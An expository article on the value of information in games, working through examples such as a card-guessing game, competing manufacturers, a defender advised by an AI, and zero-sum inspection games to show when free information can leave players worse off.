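# When Better Information Makes Players Worse Off, and Whether AI Systems That Model Each Other Better Would Fight Less

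## Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker but can hurt a player

In decision theory and game theory, the value of information is the change in a person's expected payoff when someone, usually that person but sometimes a partner or rival, learns more before acting. It is a theorem that free information is worth zero or more to her when she faces only chance. The theorem fails when she faces other people. Learning something can then leave her worse off, and in some games it leaves everyone worse off. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in 1960. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to AI, with games in which a defender does worse because she has a well-informed AI adviser. The same theory bears on whether AI systems that could predict each other more accurately would fight less.

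### One person against chance

Economists describe a choice under uncertainty as a decision problem. It consists of the possible states of the world, a probability for each state, the available actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. The payoff (or utility) covers everything the decision-maker cares about, which may include more than money. The standard theory assumes that she takes the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the action's payoffs across the states, weighted by each state's probability.

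A signal is something the decision-maker observes before she acts, such as a weather forecast, a blood test or a tip, and its content may depend on the state. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) defines an information structure for one person as a set of possible signals together with the probability of each signal in each state. A broken thermometer that reads 20 degrees in all weather fits this definition, even though its reading gives no information about the weather.

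The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Horse A races horse B tomorrow. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it does not. The bettor thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, and she does better not to bet and get 0. Now someone offers her a free, accurate weather report. Rain and sun are equally likely, and horse A has a ¾ chance of winning in the rain, while horse B has a ¾ chance in the sun. Once she knows the weather, a bet on the favoured horse has an expected payoff of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼, so the report is worth a quarter of a dollar to her.

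The statistician I. J. Good gave the general argument in 1967. Take the action that looks best now and call it *f*. Suppose the decision-maker listens to the report and then does *f* regardless. Her expected payoff, judged before the report arrives, is exactly what it was without the report, because averaging *f*'s prospects over all the possible reports gives back *f*'s original prospects. Now let her switch whenever a report makes some other action look better. A switch never lowers her expected payoff given that report, so the average over reports cannot fall either. In symbols, with $p(E)$ for the probability of report $E$ and $u$ for the payoff:

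$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E]\;\ge\;\max_f \mathbb{E}[u(f)]$$

The left side is strictly larger unless one action is best whatever the report turns out to be. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good was using, had already explained why it is never smaller: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an article that Hosiasson published in 1931 and a note that Frank Ramsey never published.

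Good's guarantee holds ex ante, before anyone learns the true state of the world, so information can still leave a decision-maker worse off on a particular day. The bettor with the weather report loses $2 a quarter of the time, on days when she would have kept her money without it.

David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one signal more informative than another if it serves at least as well in every decision problem, whatever the actions and payoffs. He showed that this holds exactly when the second signal is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with added noise that is unrelated to the state. Suppose the bettor hears the weather report over a bad telephone line that swaps "rain" and "sun" one time in four. The horse she would now back wins with probability ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝, and the bet's expected payoff is ⅝ − 2 × ⅜ = −⅛. She therefore doesn't bet, and the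 garbled report neither helps nor harms her.

Anyone who holds the clear report could produce the garbled one by tossing two coins, so the clear report can never be less useful. The converse is the deeper half of Blackwell's theorem. If a signal is not a garbling of another, it does better than the other in some decision problem. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for problems with two states. Other statisticians extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that limit. The theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, a weather report can be more useful than a vet's report on the horses for one decision and less useful for another. This is why *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) treats the ranking as a partial order.

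Philosophers have found exceptions even for the lone decision-maker. Neth points out that Good's argument assumes she is certain she will revise her probabilities correctly. A gambler who suspects that a stranger could talk her into a bad bet may have good reason to leave before hearing him out. Wheeler reaches a similar conclusion for people whose uncertainty no single probability can express. These exceptions concern one person's reasoning, and the rest of the theory here sets them aside. Neth also notes in a footnote that Good's argument, as Good himself discussed in 1974, does not work when you are deciding whether *someone else* should learn more before acting. This is closer to the problem in games. A player who becomes better informed in full view of her rivals is partly in that position, because she also changes what they know.

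### What changes when other people respond

A game is a situation in which two or more people make choices and each person's payoff depends on what the others do. A player's strategy is a complete plan for what she will do after anything she might observe, and it may include choosing at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing her own strategy alone. Game theorists usually predict that players will play a Nash equilibrium, but some equilibria are bad for everybody.

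In a Bayesian game the players are also unsure of some relevant fact. Chance picks a state, each player may receive a private signal about it, and each acts on the probabilities that follow from her signal and a starting estimate that they all share. An information structure now specifies which signal each player gets in each state, and therefore what each can work out about the others' signals. The usual models treat this structure as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. None of this matters for the bettor at the racetrack, because what she has heard doesn't affect how the horses run.

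Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game they credit to Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*. A dealer draws a card, red or black with equal probability. Ann guesses its colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If they name the same colour, each gets $2.

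If neither has seen the card, Ann does equally well with either guess. Ben gets a sure $2 if he repeats her guess and an even chance of $6 if he contradicts her, so he contradicts her. Each expects $3.

If both players see the card before they guess, Ben will name the true colour whatever Ann has said. If she was right, the true colour pays him $2 and the other colour nothing. If she was wrong, the true colour pays him $6 and copying her only $2. Ann can foresee this, so she also names the true colour, which gets her $2 instead of nothing. Each player therefore gets $2, a dollar less than they could expect without seeing the card, even though the information was free, accurate and equally shared. They lose money because different guesses pay $6 in total and matching guesses only $4, and once both players know the colour, their guesses match.

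Savage's remedy does not help them. Suppose the card is red, and they promise each other to play as if they had not looked. Ann will be tempted to say "red", since she wins $6 if Ben keeps his promise to contradict her. Ben knows that "red" is right, so he gets nothing if he keeps his promise and $2 if he breaks it. The promise is worthless without commitment, which means a way to fix their actions in advance so that they cannot change them later, such as wearing blindfolds.

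Good's argument fails in a game because a player's payoff also depends on what the others do. His decision-maker could always get her old payoff by sticking to her old action. In a game, once the others believe she is informed, they act differently than they did when they believed she was ignorant, so her old action may earn less than before.

The same thing can happen when only one side learns anything. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use an example from economics in which two manufacturers compete. Suppose that the price of a good is 12 minus the total amount the two firms make, and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose their output at the same moment, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing her own. The leader makes 6 units,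 the follower's best reply is 3, and the price drops to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. She would like to announce that she will make 4 units whatever he does, but once he has made 6, making 4 would earn her 8 and making 3 earns her 9. The leader can work this out too, so he has no reason to believe her.

There is no general limit on how much damage better information can do. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games (2024)* contains a two-player game in which one player is forgetful. Under the paper's notion of equilibrium, the players get 2 and 1. If the forgetful player is given perfect memory, her payoff falls to 0 and the other player's can fall arbitrarily close to 0.

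Harm is only one possible result of better information. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of nearly every combination, in which information helps both players, helps only the one who receives it, helps only the one who does not, or hurts both. In some classes of games, a player can never lose by learning more. These include zero-sum games, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

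### Measuring the value

In *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, Dreef and Borm (2003) imagine a poker player who could pay an accomplice to hold up a mirror behind her opponent. The value of the information is the most she should be willing to pay, which may depend on whether her opponent has hired an accomplice too.

The value of a change in information to a player is her expected equilibrium payoff after the change minus her expected equilibrium payoff before it. In the card game, showing the card to both players has a value of 2 − 3 = −1 for each. Letting the follower see the leader's output has a value of 9 − 16 = −7 for the follower and 18 − 16 = +2 for the leader, who learns nothing.

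To measure how information affects a player, we compare that player's payoff in a game with the information to their payoff in the same game without it. This is easy to confuse with comparing better-informed and worse-informed players within a single game. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) keep these comparisons separate in their work on competing firms. A firm might earn more than its worse-informed rivals and still earn less than it would have if nobody had known anything.

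Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to comparing equilibria across two games. He would place both situations inside one larger game, in which the players lack complete information about the interaction they are in. He shows that a player in this larger game cannot be worse off in equilibrium when her own information improves and everyone else's stays the same. This result does not apply to Ann and Ben, because the card game changes what both of them know. It does show more precisely where the harm comes from. As Lehrer and Rosenberg summarise Neyman, a player might turn information down because the others would know that she was getting it. Subtracting one game's equilibrium payoff from the other's is still the right method when the others would know.

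A harder problem is that many games have several equilibria. Suppose two people each choose Left or Right. They get 3 each if both choose Left, 1 each if both choose Right, and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If the players then learn the temperature in Lisbon, which has no bearing on the game, both equilibria remain. An analyst who compares Right before the news with Left after it will value the information at +2 per player, and one who makes the opposite comparison will value it at −2.

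Researchers handle multiple equilibria in different ways, which affects what their results mean. *Value of Information in Social Learning (2025)* considers a strict test, in which the better information must beat every equilibrium under the worse information, and finds it too strong. In the Left–Right game, an information structure would fail that test against itself. The paper's weaker test requires only that for each equilibrium under the old information, some equilibrium under the new information leaves everybody at least as well off. The temperature in Lisbon passes this test, but so would a change that kept the old equilibria and added a disastrous one. *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery? (2026)* proves that sharing helps by comparing two specific equilibria, and warns that the result does not extend to every equilibrium, or even to the best or worst one.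 Bertschinger and colleagues track a single equilibrium while the information changes by a tiny amount. They find that nearly every game can then show a negative value of information, unless one restricts beforehand which changes to the game are allowed. A claim that information "helps" or "hurts" in a game with several equilibria is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which equilibria are being compared.

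### Fighting less and being better off

When the game is a conflict, people often confuse how often the parties fight with how well off they are. The value of information is measured by how well off they are. It seems natural that parties who fight less would be better off, because most fights destroy value, so some division without a fight would have suited both sides better. If information prevents one of these fights and the parties settle on such a division, both gain.

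But information can also change the terms on which people avoid conflict. Suppose a large company leaves a smaller competitor alone for fear of a lawsuit. Once it learns that the small firm could never afford to sue, it may take the firm's customers. The small firm is then worse off, even though no lawsuit ever takes place.

Fighting can even become rarer while the defender's losses grow. In one game by Mattsson and colleagues, introducing an AI that can prove the defender's strength leads the attacker to attack half the time instead of always. Yet the defender's expected payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, because the remaining attacks are major ones, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

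## Establish who learns what, and who knows that they have learned it

The same news may help or hurt a player, depending on who else receives it and who knows that she has it. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, use terms that partly go back to Levine and Ponssard (1977). Information is public if every player receives it. It is private if one player receives it, the other does not, and this is common knowledge. It is secret if one player receives it, the other has no idea that she has, and she knows that he has no idea.

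Suppose two people want to buy a painting at auction, and an expert knows whether it is genuine. If she announces her opinion to the room, the information is public. If she takes one bidder aside and tells him while the other watches, it is private. If she telephones one bidder the night before and nobody else finds out, it is secret. People would ordinarily call both the conversation and the phone call "private", but in a game one can help the player who gets the information while the other hurts him.

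### A defender whose adviser is no secret

Mattsson and colleagues show that a competent, well-meaning AI can hurt the person it advises even when she alone hears the advice. In their game, the state of the world is A or B with equal probability. A defender either guesses the state or declines to guess. At the same moment, an attacker chooses L or R. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

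| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is right half the time. Guessing is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 10 = −4 on average if the attacker chooses L and −3 if he chooses R, so the defender declines to guess whatever she expects him to do. The attacker can work this out, so he chooses R, which gives him 1 instead of 0 and gives the defender 3.

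We now add an AI that knows the state and can tell the defender without the attacker hearing. In both columns, a correct guess is better for her than declining, so an AI that acts in her interest will always tell her. The attacker doesn't learn the state, but he knows that the AI is there and what it will do. He therefore expects a correct guess and chooses L, and the defender gets 2. This is 1 less than she gets without the AI, in both state A and state B. The attacker gets 1 with or without the AI, so he gains nothing from her loss.

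The best cell for the defender, where she gets 4, is the one she would reach if the AI informed her in secret. The attacker would still expect her to decline, and would still choose R. The payoffs also settle what would happen if the attacker wrongly believed that she had such an AI. He would choose L, she would decline for want of anything better, and she would get 1. Here is the defender's payoff in all of these situations:

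| | Attacker thinks she doesn't know the state | Attacker thinks she knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the state | 3 | 1 |
| She knows the state | 4 | 2 |

Knowing the state raises her payoff by 1 in either column, as we would expect from Good's argument. The attacker's belief that she knows it lowers her payoff by 2 in either row. When the AI informs her privately, both changes occur, and she ends up 1 worse off. The whole loss comes from the attacker's belief. She is worst off when the attacker believes she knows the state but she does not.

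She can't fix this by promising to ignore the advice. If the attacker believed her and chose R, she would get 4 by guessing and only 3 by keeping her word.

### When the rival does not find out

In that game only the defender loses. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, compares three versions of a game in which both players can lose, and in which the sign of the value depends on a single belief. A game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler reproduces, yields the same payoffs as Liu's if one sets its free parameter to ⅓. Two states are equally likely. Player 1 chooses T or B, and Player 2 chooses L, M or R. Player 1's payoff comes first:

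| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, ⅔ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, ⅔ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

For Player 2, L is the safe choice, while M and R are bets on the state. If she knows nothing about the state, either bet gets her an average of 1½ against B and ½ against T, and L does better in both cases. So she plays L, Player 1 responds with B, and each gets 2.

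Suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows that she has. She now plays R in state 1 and M in state 2, because the winning bet gives her more than L whatever Player 1 does. B would then give Player 1 nothing, so he plays T, and each player gets 1.

In Liu's last version, Player 2 learns the state, but Player 1 still believes she thinks both states are equally likely. He plays B, as he did at the start. She plays R in state 1 and M in state 2, and she gets 3 while he gets 0. She has the same information and uses it the same way as when she got 1. Learning the state lowers her payoff by 1 if he knows she has learned it and raises it by 1 if he doesn't.

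Wheeler connects Osborne's example with George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market. A dealer knows which of his cars are bad. The customer can't tell, but she knows that the dealer can, so she suspects any car he is willing to sell and may buy nothing. The usual remedy is a warranty, which in effect reveals to customers what the dealer knows. Wheeler points out that making the dealer as ignorant as his customers would also restore the market.

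Secrecy does not protect every player who learns something new. Liu gives an example in which the players cannot settle on one probability for an event, so they judge each option by its worst case over a range of probabilities. News can widen that range, which makes the worst cases worse. In the example, the better-informed player would rather not have learned the news, even if her rival never found out that she had. Secret information can't hurt players with ordinary probabilities in this way, and nearly all of this theory is about such players. The rival behaves as he would have done anyway, so the player is effectively in the same position as a bettor at the racetrack.

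### The strength of people who cannot be told

A player can benefit from being known to be ignorant. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, tried this out with informal questionnaires. He asked people to imagine that they and a partner were at different places on a map, unable to communicate, and had to meet without walking further than necessary. In one variant, only one of the two knew the other's position, and both were aware of this. Most of those who didn't know their partner's position stayed put, and nearly everyone who did know it walked the whole way.

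He found the same pattern in a game with no map. Two players each pick one of five letters, and they win prizes only if they pick the same one. Each letter carries different prizes for each player. When one player knew both lists of prizes and the other knew only her own, the informed player mostly gave in and picked the letter that his partner liked best. Both knew that he could do her this favour and that she couldn't return it, because she did not know what he liked.

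In both games the players badly need to coordinate, and the one who can adjust does. Schelling suggests that a radio that can send but not receive would be better still. Its owner can announce where he is and say that he will wait there, and his partner has no way to send him a counterproposal, even a good one.

A threat also needs someone to receive it. Schelling's example is Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, in which Angelo holds a prisoner whom he means to kill but has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, Angelo, who wants her, can threaten to torture her brother unless she submits. Her visit left her worse off, because Angelo could not have made the threat if she had been unknown or out of reach.

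Schelling adds that being unable to receive a threat protects someone only if the person making the threat knows about it. If he wrongly thinks the threat will get through, he may make it, see it ignored and have to carry it out, which harms both sides. This is why Schelling recommends that soldiers facing a riot be strangers to the crowd and also look as if no message is reaching them, by keeping moving, avoiding eye contact and not reacting to jeers. Secrecy matters for the defender too, who is not made worse off by knowing the state if he knows it secretly.

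### Seeing what the other side has done

So far the information has mostly been about the state of the world or the other player's position. A player can also learn what her rival has just done by watching him, paying an informer or, if the rival is a computer program, simulating it (running a copy to see what it will do).

The two manufacturers from the previous section are the standard case. Once the follower could see the leader's output, the leader made 6 units instead of 4, and the follower's profit fell from 16 to 9. Bertschinger and colleagues explain that the leader changes his move because he knows what the follower will see.

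We can separate the effect of her seeing his output from the effect of his knowing that she sees it. Suppose she has a spy in his factory and he doesn't know. He makes 4 as before, the spy reports 4, and her best reply is still 4. She earns 16, and the spy has told her nothing she couldn't have predicted. Now suppose there is no spy, but the leader is convinced there is one. He makes 6. If she realises what he is thinking, she makes 3 and earns 9, exactly as if she had been watching. If she doesn't, she makes 4 and earns 8. The entire loss of 7 therefore comes from the leader's confidence that she will see his output before she chooses her own.

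The spy is worthless here because the leader's choice is predictable. In many other games a player chooses at random to avoid being predictable, so seeing his choice is worth paying for. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies what happens when one player can pay an informer, called an oracle, for this information. The oracle either reveals the rival's choice or stays silent, and a larger payment buys a higher chance of an answer. The rival knows that the oracle might answer but never learns whether it has.

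In their first example, each player picks option 1 or option 2. If they both pick option 1, the rival pays the buyer 1. If they both pick option 2, he pays her 2. Otherwise, he pays nothing. Without an oracle, each picks option 1 two-thirds of the time, and the buyer receives ⅔ on average.

As answers become cheaper, the buyer at first buys more of them. When the oracle is silent, she picks option 1 more often, which keeps the rival indifferent between his options, so he plays as before. Once she has bought a 50% chance of an answer, she always picks option 1 when the oracle is silent. The rival then loses 1 for certain if he picks option 1. If he picks option 2, he loses 2 half the time, when the oracle reveals his choice. If the price falls further, she doesn't buy more answers. Instead, the rival picks option 2 less and less often, because a well-informed opponent could inflict a large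 loss on him there.

If the buyer secretly got free answers, the rival wouldn't adjust, and she would collect 1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time, for an average of 4/3. Because he does adjust, her payoff only approaches 1 as the price falls towards zero. She still gains from cheap information, but he halves her gain by moving to the safe option. Young and Belmonte also analyse a game with a third option, on which the rival could lose 4. As answers get cheaper, he abandons that option first, and then the one on which he could lose 2.

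They also prove that any equilibrium without random choices remains an equilibrium when players can pay to consult an oracle, since nobody pays to hear what she can already predict. Likewise, if the follower in the manufacturers' game had to pay a penny to see the leader's output, and the leader couldn't tell whether she had paid, both firms making 4 units would remain an equilibrium. The leader profits from going first only if he can be sure that the follower looks.

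### Neyman's objection

These all compare the equilibria of two different games, a method Neyman rejects. In the second game, the player's rivals have also learned that she is informed. Neyman would instead use one larger game that contains both situations, where her rivals need not learn this.

We can turn the defender's problem into such a game. The defender has the AI with probability *q*, and the attacker knows *q* but not whether she has it. A defender with the AI guesses correctly, and a defender without it declines. Choosing L therefore earns the attacker *q* on average, and choosing R earns him 1 − *q*. If *q* is below one half, he chooses R, and the defender gets 4 with the AI and 3 without it. If *q* is above one half, he chooses L, and she gets 2 with the AI and 1 without it. In both cases, having the AI makes her better off by 1.

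This is an instance of what Neyman proves in general. The attacker can't tell whether she is informed, so he has to act the same way in both cases. She can therefore treat his behavior as fixed, and Good's argument applies again. The attacker needn't be mistaken about anything. Teneketzis and Castanon's definition of secret information requires a rival who suspects nothing, whereas this attacker knows the exact odds that she is informed.

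But the same game also shows that the result is little help in deciding whether to have an AI adviser at all. Averaged over whether she has the AI, the defender's payoff is 3 + *q* when *q* is below one half and 1 + *q* when it is above. If defenders like her have the AI four times in ten, they average 3.4, compared with 3 in a world without it. If they have it six times in ten, they average 1.6. Given what attackers believe, each defender would be right to want the AI, but all of them would do better if attackers knew it was rare. Keeping secret which defenders have the AI protects them less as attackers learn how common it has become.

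Liu avoids Neyman's objection to using two games by putting both versions inside one decision problem. Player 2 first chooses between the version in which she learns the state and the version in which she does not, and then plays the one she chose. She chooses not to learn the state, according to Liu, because her first choice changes the probabilities she should assign to her opponent's moves, which never happens to someone betting on horses. Each version has only one equilibrium, so the problem of choosing among several does not arise.

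Neyman shows that knowledge in itself does a player no harm. His result applies when her rivals don't know she has gained it, as when she reads a document that they don't know has leaked. She can still be harmed if they see her acquire it, as when a company announces a new forecasting system.

### Who gains and who loses

Bassan and colleagues, whose examples show information helping both players, only its receiver, only the other player or nobody, conclude that what matters in a game is "interactive knowledge", meaning what the players know about each other's knowledge, and not simply what each of them knows. A single set of payoffs can in fact produce all four results. The one below belongs to the family of games that Levine and Ponssard introduced and Teneketzis and Castanon studied. Each of two players chooses X or Y:

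| | Both choose X | Both choose Y | One chooses X, the other Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (probability 0.6) | 10 each | 0 each | X earns 7, Y earns 6 |
| State 2 (probability 0.4) | 6 each | 7 each | X earns 0, Y earns 10 |

A player who knows the state should choose X in state 1 and Y in state 2, whatever the other does. If neither knows, X is better on average, so both choose X and expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

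If both players learn the state, they both choose X in state 1 and Y in state 2, and each has an expected payoff of 8.8. Public information helps both players here, but only by 0.4.

If one player secretly learns the state, the other keeps choosing X. The informed player gets 10 in both states, because they both choose X in state 1 and she alone switches to Y in state 2. The uninformed player gets 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, an average of 6. She gains 1.6 and he loses 2.4.

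Now suppose she alone learns the state, and he knows that she has. He can see that X would leave him with nothing in state 2. X is worth 6 to him on average and Y is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4, so he chooses Y, the safer option. She then gets 7 in both states. Her expected payoff has fallen by 1.4 and his by 2.

To get the remaining result, in which only the uninformed player gains, Teneketzis and Castanon drop the usual assumption that the players start from the same estimate. Suppose he thinks state 1 has probability 0.6, which is correct, but she thinks it has probability 0.4, and each assumes that the other agrees. With no information, she chooses Y and he chooses X. At the true probabilities, she averages 7.6 and he averages 4.2. If she then learns the state privately, he plays safe as before, so she gets 7 and he gets 6.4. The information lowers her payoff by 0.6 and raises his by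 2.2. This can't happen in this family of games when the players share an estimate, because the uninformed player then loses whenever the informed player does.

| How the information arrives | Change for the player who receives it | Change for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly (both receive it) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Secretly | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| Privately, with a shared estimate | −1.4 | −2.0 |
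| Privately, with different estimates | −0.6 | +2.2 |

The payoffs and the true probabilities are the same in every row, so an analyst cannot tell from these alone whether information will do harm. She also has to find out who will hear it, who will know that they have heard it, and what each side assumes about the other's beliefs.

Public information is the simplest arrangement to analyse because it leaves the least doubt about who knows what, but it can still do harm, as it did when the dealer showed both Ann and Ben the card. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) extends Blackwell's ranking to sources that inform all players publicly. It ranks one source above another if, in every game, the first can match the set of equilibrium outcomes that the second produces. The ranking is based on which outcomes a source can bring about, so a higher-ranked source can still bring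 about bad ones.

In some families of games, though, the players' interests determine who gains from better information. Basar and Ho (1974) show that in a standard model with quadratic costs and normally distributed uncertainty, better information for either player lowers the average costs of both. In a model of two competing firms, better information for one raises its own average profit and lowers the other's. They relate these results to features of team problems, in which everyone has the same goal, and of zero-sum games.

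## Check whether the players' interests make information safe

In some games a player cannot lose by learning more, even if her rivals watch her learn it. Whether this is true of a game depends on how the players' interests relate, and an analyst can often tell from the payoff table.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

Suppose an inspector guards two roads into a country, one along the coast and one over the mountains, and can search only one of them each day. A smuggler picks a road. If she catches him, she gains 1 and he loses 1, and otherwise neither gains anything. On half of all days the scanner at the mountain checkpoint is out of order, and a search there finds nothing. The payoffs are those of an example by Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*

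If neither knows whether the scanner works, the inspector should search the coast one day in three and the mountains two days in three. She then catches the smuggler a third of the time, whichever road he takes. If she alone knows, she can search the coast when the scanner is out of order and the mountains when it works, which catches him half the time on either road. If both know, he drives safely over the mountains on the bad days and has an even chance on the others, so she catches him a quarter of the time. Her expected payoff in each case is:

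| | Smuggler doesn't know | Smuggler knows |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector doesn't know | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Inspector knows | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The inspector's payoff never falls when only she learns something (moving down a column), and it never rises when only the smuggler does (moving right along a row).

This holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game, because all the equilibria of such a game give the same payoff, called its value. The value is the most that a player can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does:

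$$v=\max_{s}\,\min_{t}\,u(s,t)$$

Here $u$ is her expected payoff, $s$ runs over her strategies and $t$ over his. When she learns more, she keeps all her old strategies and gains new ones that depend on what she learns, while his strategies stay the same. The maximum over a larger set of strategies cannot be smaller, so $v$ cannot fall. This holds even if he knows she is better informed, because the formula already computes her payoff against the reply that is worst for her.

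Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, warn that "she can always ignore the news" does not prove this by itself, since her opponent may change what he does. The proof also requires that her old strategy guaranteed her old payoff whatever he did. The defender with the AI adviser had no such guarantee. Declining to guess gave her 3 as long as the attacker chose R, but it guaranteed her only 1.

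The players must also agree on the probabilities of the states. Suppose their payoffs sum to zero in each of two states, but one player is certain of the first state and the other is certain of the second. Each player then cares only about their own payoffs in the state they expect, and these need not be opposed. You can write any two-player game as a zero-sum game in this way, including games in which information hurts.

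The guarantee also doesn't cover news that reaches both players. Telling both about the scanner lowers the inspector's payoff by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that public information in zero-sum games can help a player at one step and hurt her at the next, by any amount. The only restriction is that her overall payoff must be a sum of separate contributions, one for each signal the players might receive. When she alone learns, the only restriction is that finer information never lowers her payoff.

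Her advantage can still vanish if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the scanner either works every day or never works, and only the inspector knows which. Each side sees where the other went but not what the search found. If she always acts on her knowledge, searching the coast when the scanner is out of order, the smuggler eventually works out why, and she ends up with an average of about 1/4. If she acts as if she knew nothing, she gets 1/3. A formula by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, which Lehrer and Rosenberg extend in their work on repeated games, shows that no plan does better in the long run. Knowing whether the scanner works is therefore worth 1/6 on a single day and nothing over a long series of days, but its value never becomes negative. Lehrer and Rosenberg also show that one signal beats another in every repeated game of this type exactly when it is more informative in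 Blackwell's sense.

The comparison is harder when both players' signals change at once. Marcin Pęski solved it for finite zero-sum games, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended his theorem to infinite sets of signals. Information structure A is at least as good for a player as structure B in every zero-sum game exactly when one can turn A into B by adding noise to her signals and then removing noise from her opponent's, neither of which can help her.

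Games that aren't zero-sum usually have no single payoff to compare, so some researchers compare the outcomes possible under each information structure. Lehrer and Rosenberg mention that Olivier Gossner did this in 2000 with correlated equilibria, in which players may base their choices on related random signals. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a similar ranking by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, under which more information always shrinks a certain set of equilibria. In equilibrium, a player's action must be her best choice given everything she knows, so each new piece of information adds a condition the equilibrium must meet. The outcomes this rules out may be the good ones. When Ann and Ben see the card, for example, they can no longer name different colours in equilibrium, which had earned them $3 each.

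### Teams against teams

The zero-sum guarantee becomes more fragile when each side is a team whose members can't fully coordinate. Suppose the scanner always works, but catching the smuggler takes two inspectors on his road. If both follow a coin toss that he can't see, they catch him half the time. If each has to choose alone, they can guarantee catching him at most a quarter of the time, by each picking a road at random.

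The smuggler can't hold the team below one half with any fixed plan, because its members could both go to the road he uses more often. The most the team can guarantee is therefore less than the least he can hold it to, and no pair of plans is stable. This means the game has no value to compare before and after the team learns something. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that, under some technical conditions, an equilibrium exists if the members of each team share a source of randomness. More information then cannot hurt a team.

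Treating the inspectors as separate players restores an equilibrium, but it also creates another in which they never catch the smuggler, even though they want exactly the same thing. If both inspectors always search the coast and the smuggler always takes the mountain road, neither inspector gains by moving alone. News that shifted them into this equilibrium from the one in which everyone chooses at random would reduce their chance of catching him from a quarter to zero.

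When the teams' interests are not opposed, information can hurt both teams even if they coordinate perfectly. In an example by Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, each team tries to get the average of its members' numbers close to a target between 0 and 1, and loses 2 if the *other* team hits the target exactly. If nobody knows the target, an exact hit has probability zero, so both teams aim for ½ and each has an expected loss of 1/6. If everybody knows it, both teams hit it and each loses 2.

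### When everyone wants the same outcome

Information can also be safe for the opposite reason, that the players have nothing to fight over. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is Pareto-efficient if no other possible profile gives some player more without giving another less. *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan and colleagues, considers games in which exactly one profile is Pareto-efficient once the players have the better information. It proves that this profile is an equilibrium payoff and that it gives every player at least as much as any equilibrium under coarser information.

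If only one profile is efficient, it must give every player her highest possible payoff. Otherwise, some other profile would be better for one of them, and that profile would either be efficient or be dominated by one that is. No player can gain by deviating from a profile that already gives her the maximum, so it is an equilibrium. Players with finer information can ignore the extra detail, so every payoff a player could get before is still possible, and none can exceed the maximum she gets in the equilibrium under finer information.

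The X–Y game from the previous section, in which private information hurt both players, fails this condition because of one payoff. In state 2, both players get 7 if they both choose Y, but a player who chooses Y while the other chooses X gets 10, so each would rather be the only one choosing Y. If we change the 10 to a 5, the best outcome for both players is to match on X in state 1 and on Y in state 2. Telling both of them the state then creates an equilibrium in which each gets 8.8, the most either could get.

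The theorem guarantees only that the good equilibrium exists. In the altered game, matching on X is also an equilibrium in state 2, with a payoff of 6 instead of 7. Players with identical interests can still get stuck in this worse equilibrium, just as the two inspectors could.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. If a set of payoff profiles has straight edges or flat faces and more than one efficient point, then some game has exactly that range of possible payoffs (counting random mixtures) and can be harmed by information. In that game, some player would do better in an equilibrium with coarser information than in any equilibrium with finer information. So when players disagree at all about which outcome is best, the range of payoffs alone can't show that information is safe.

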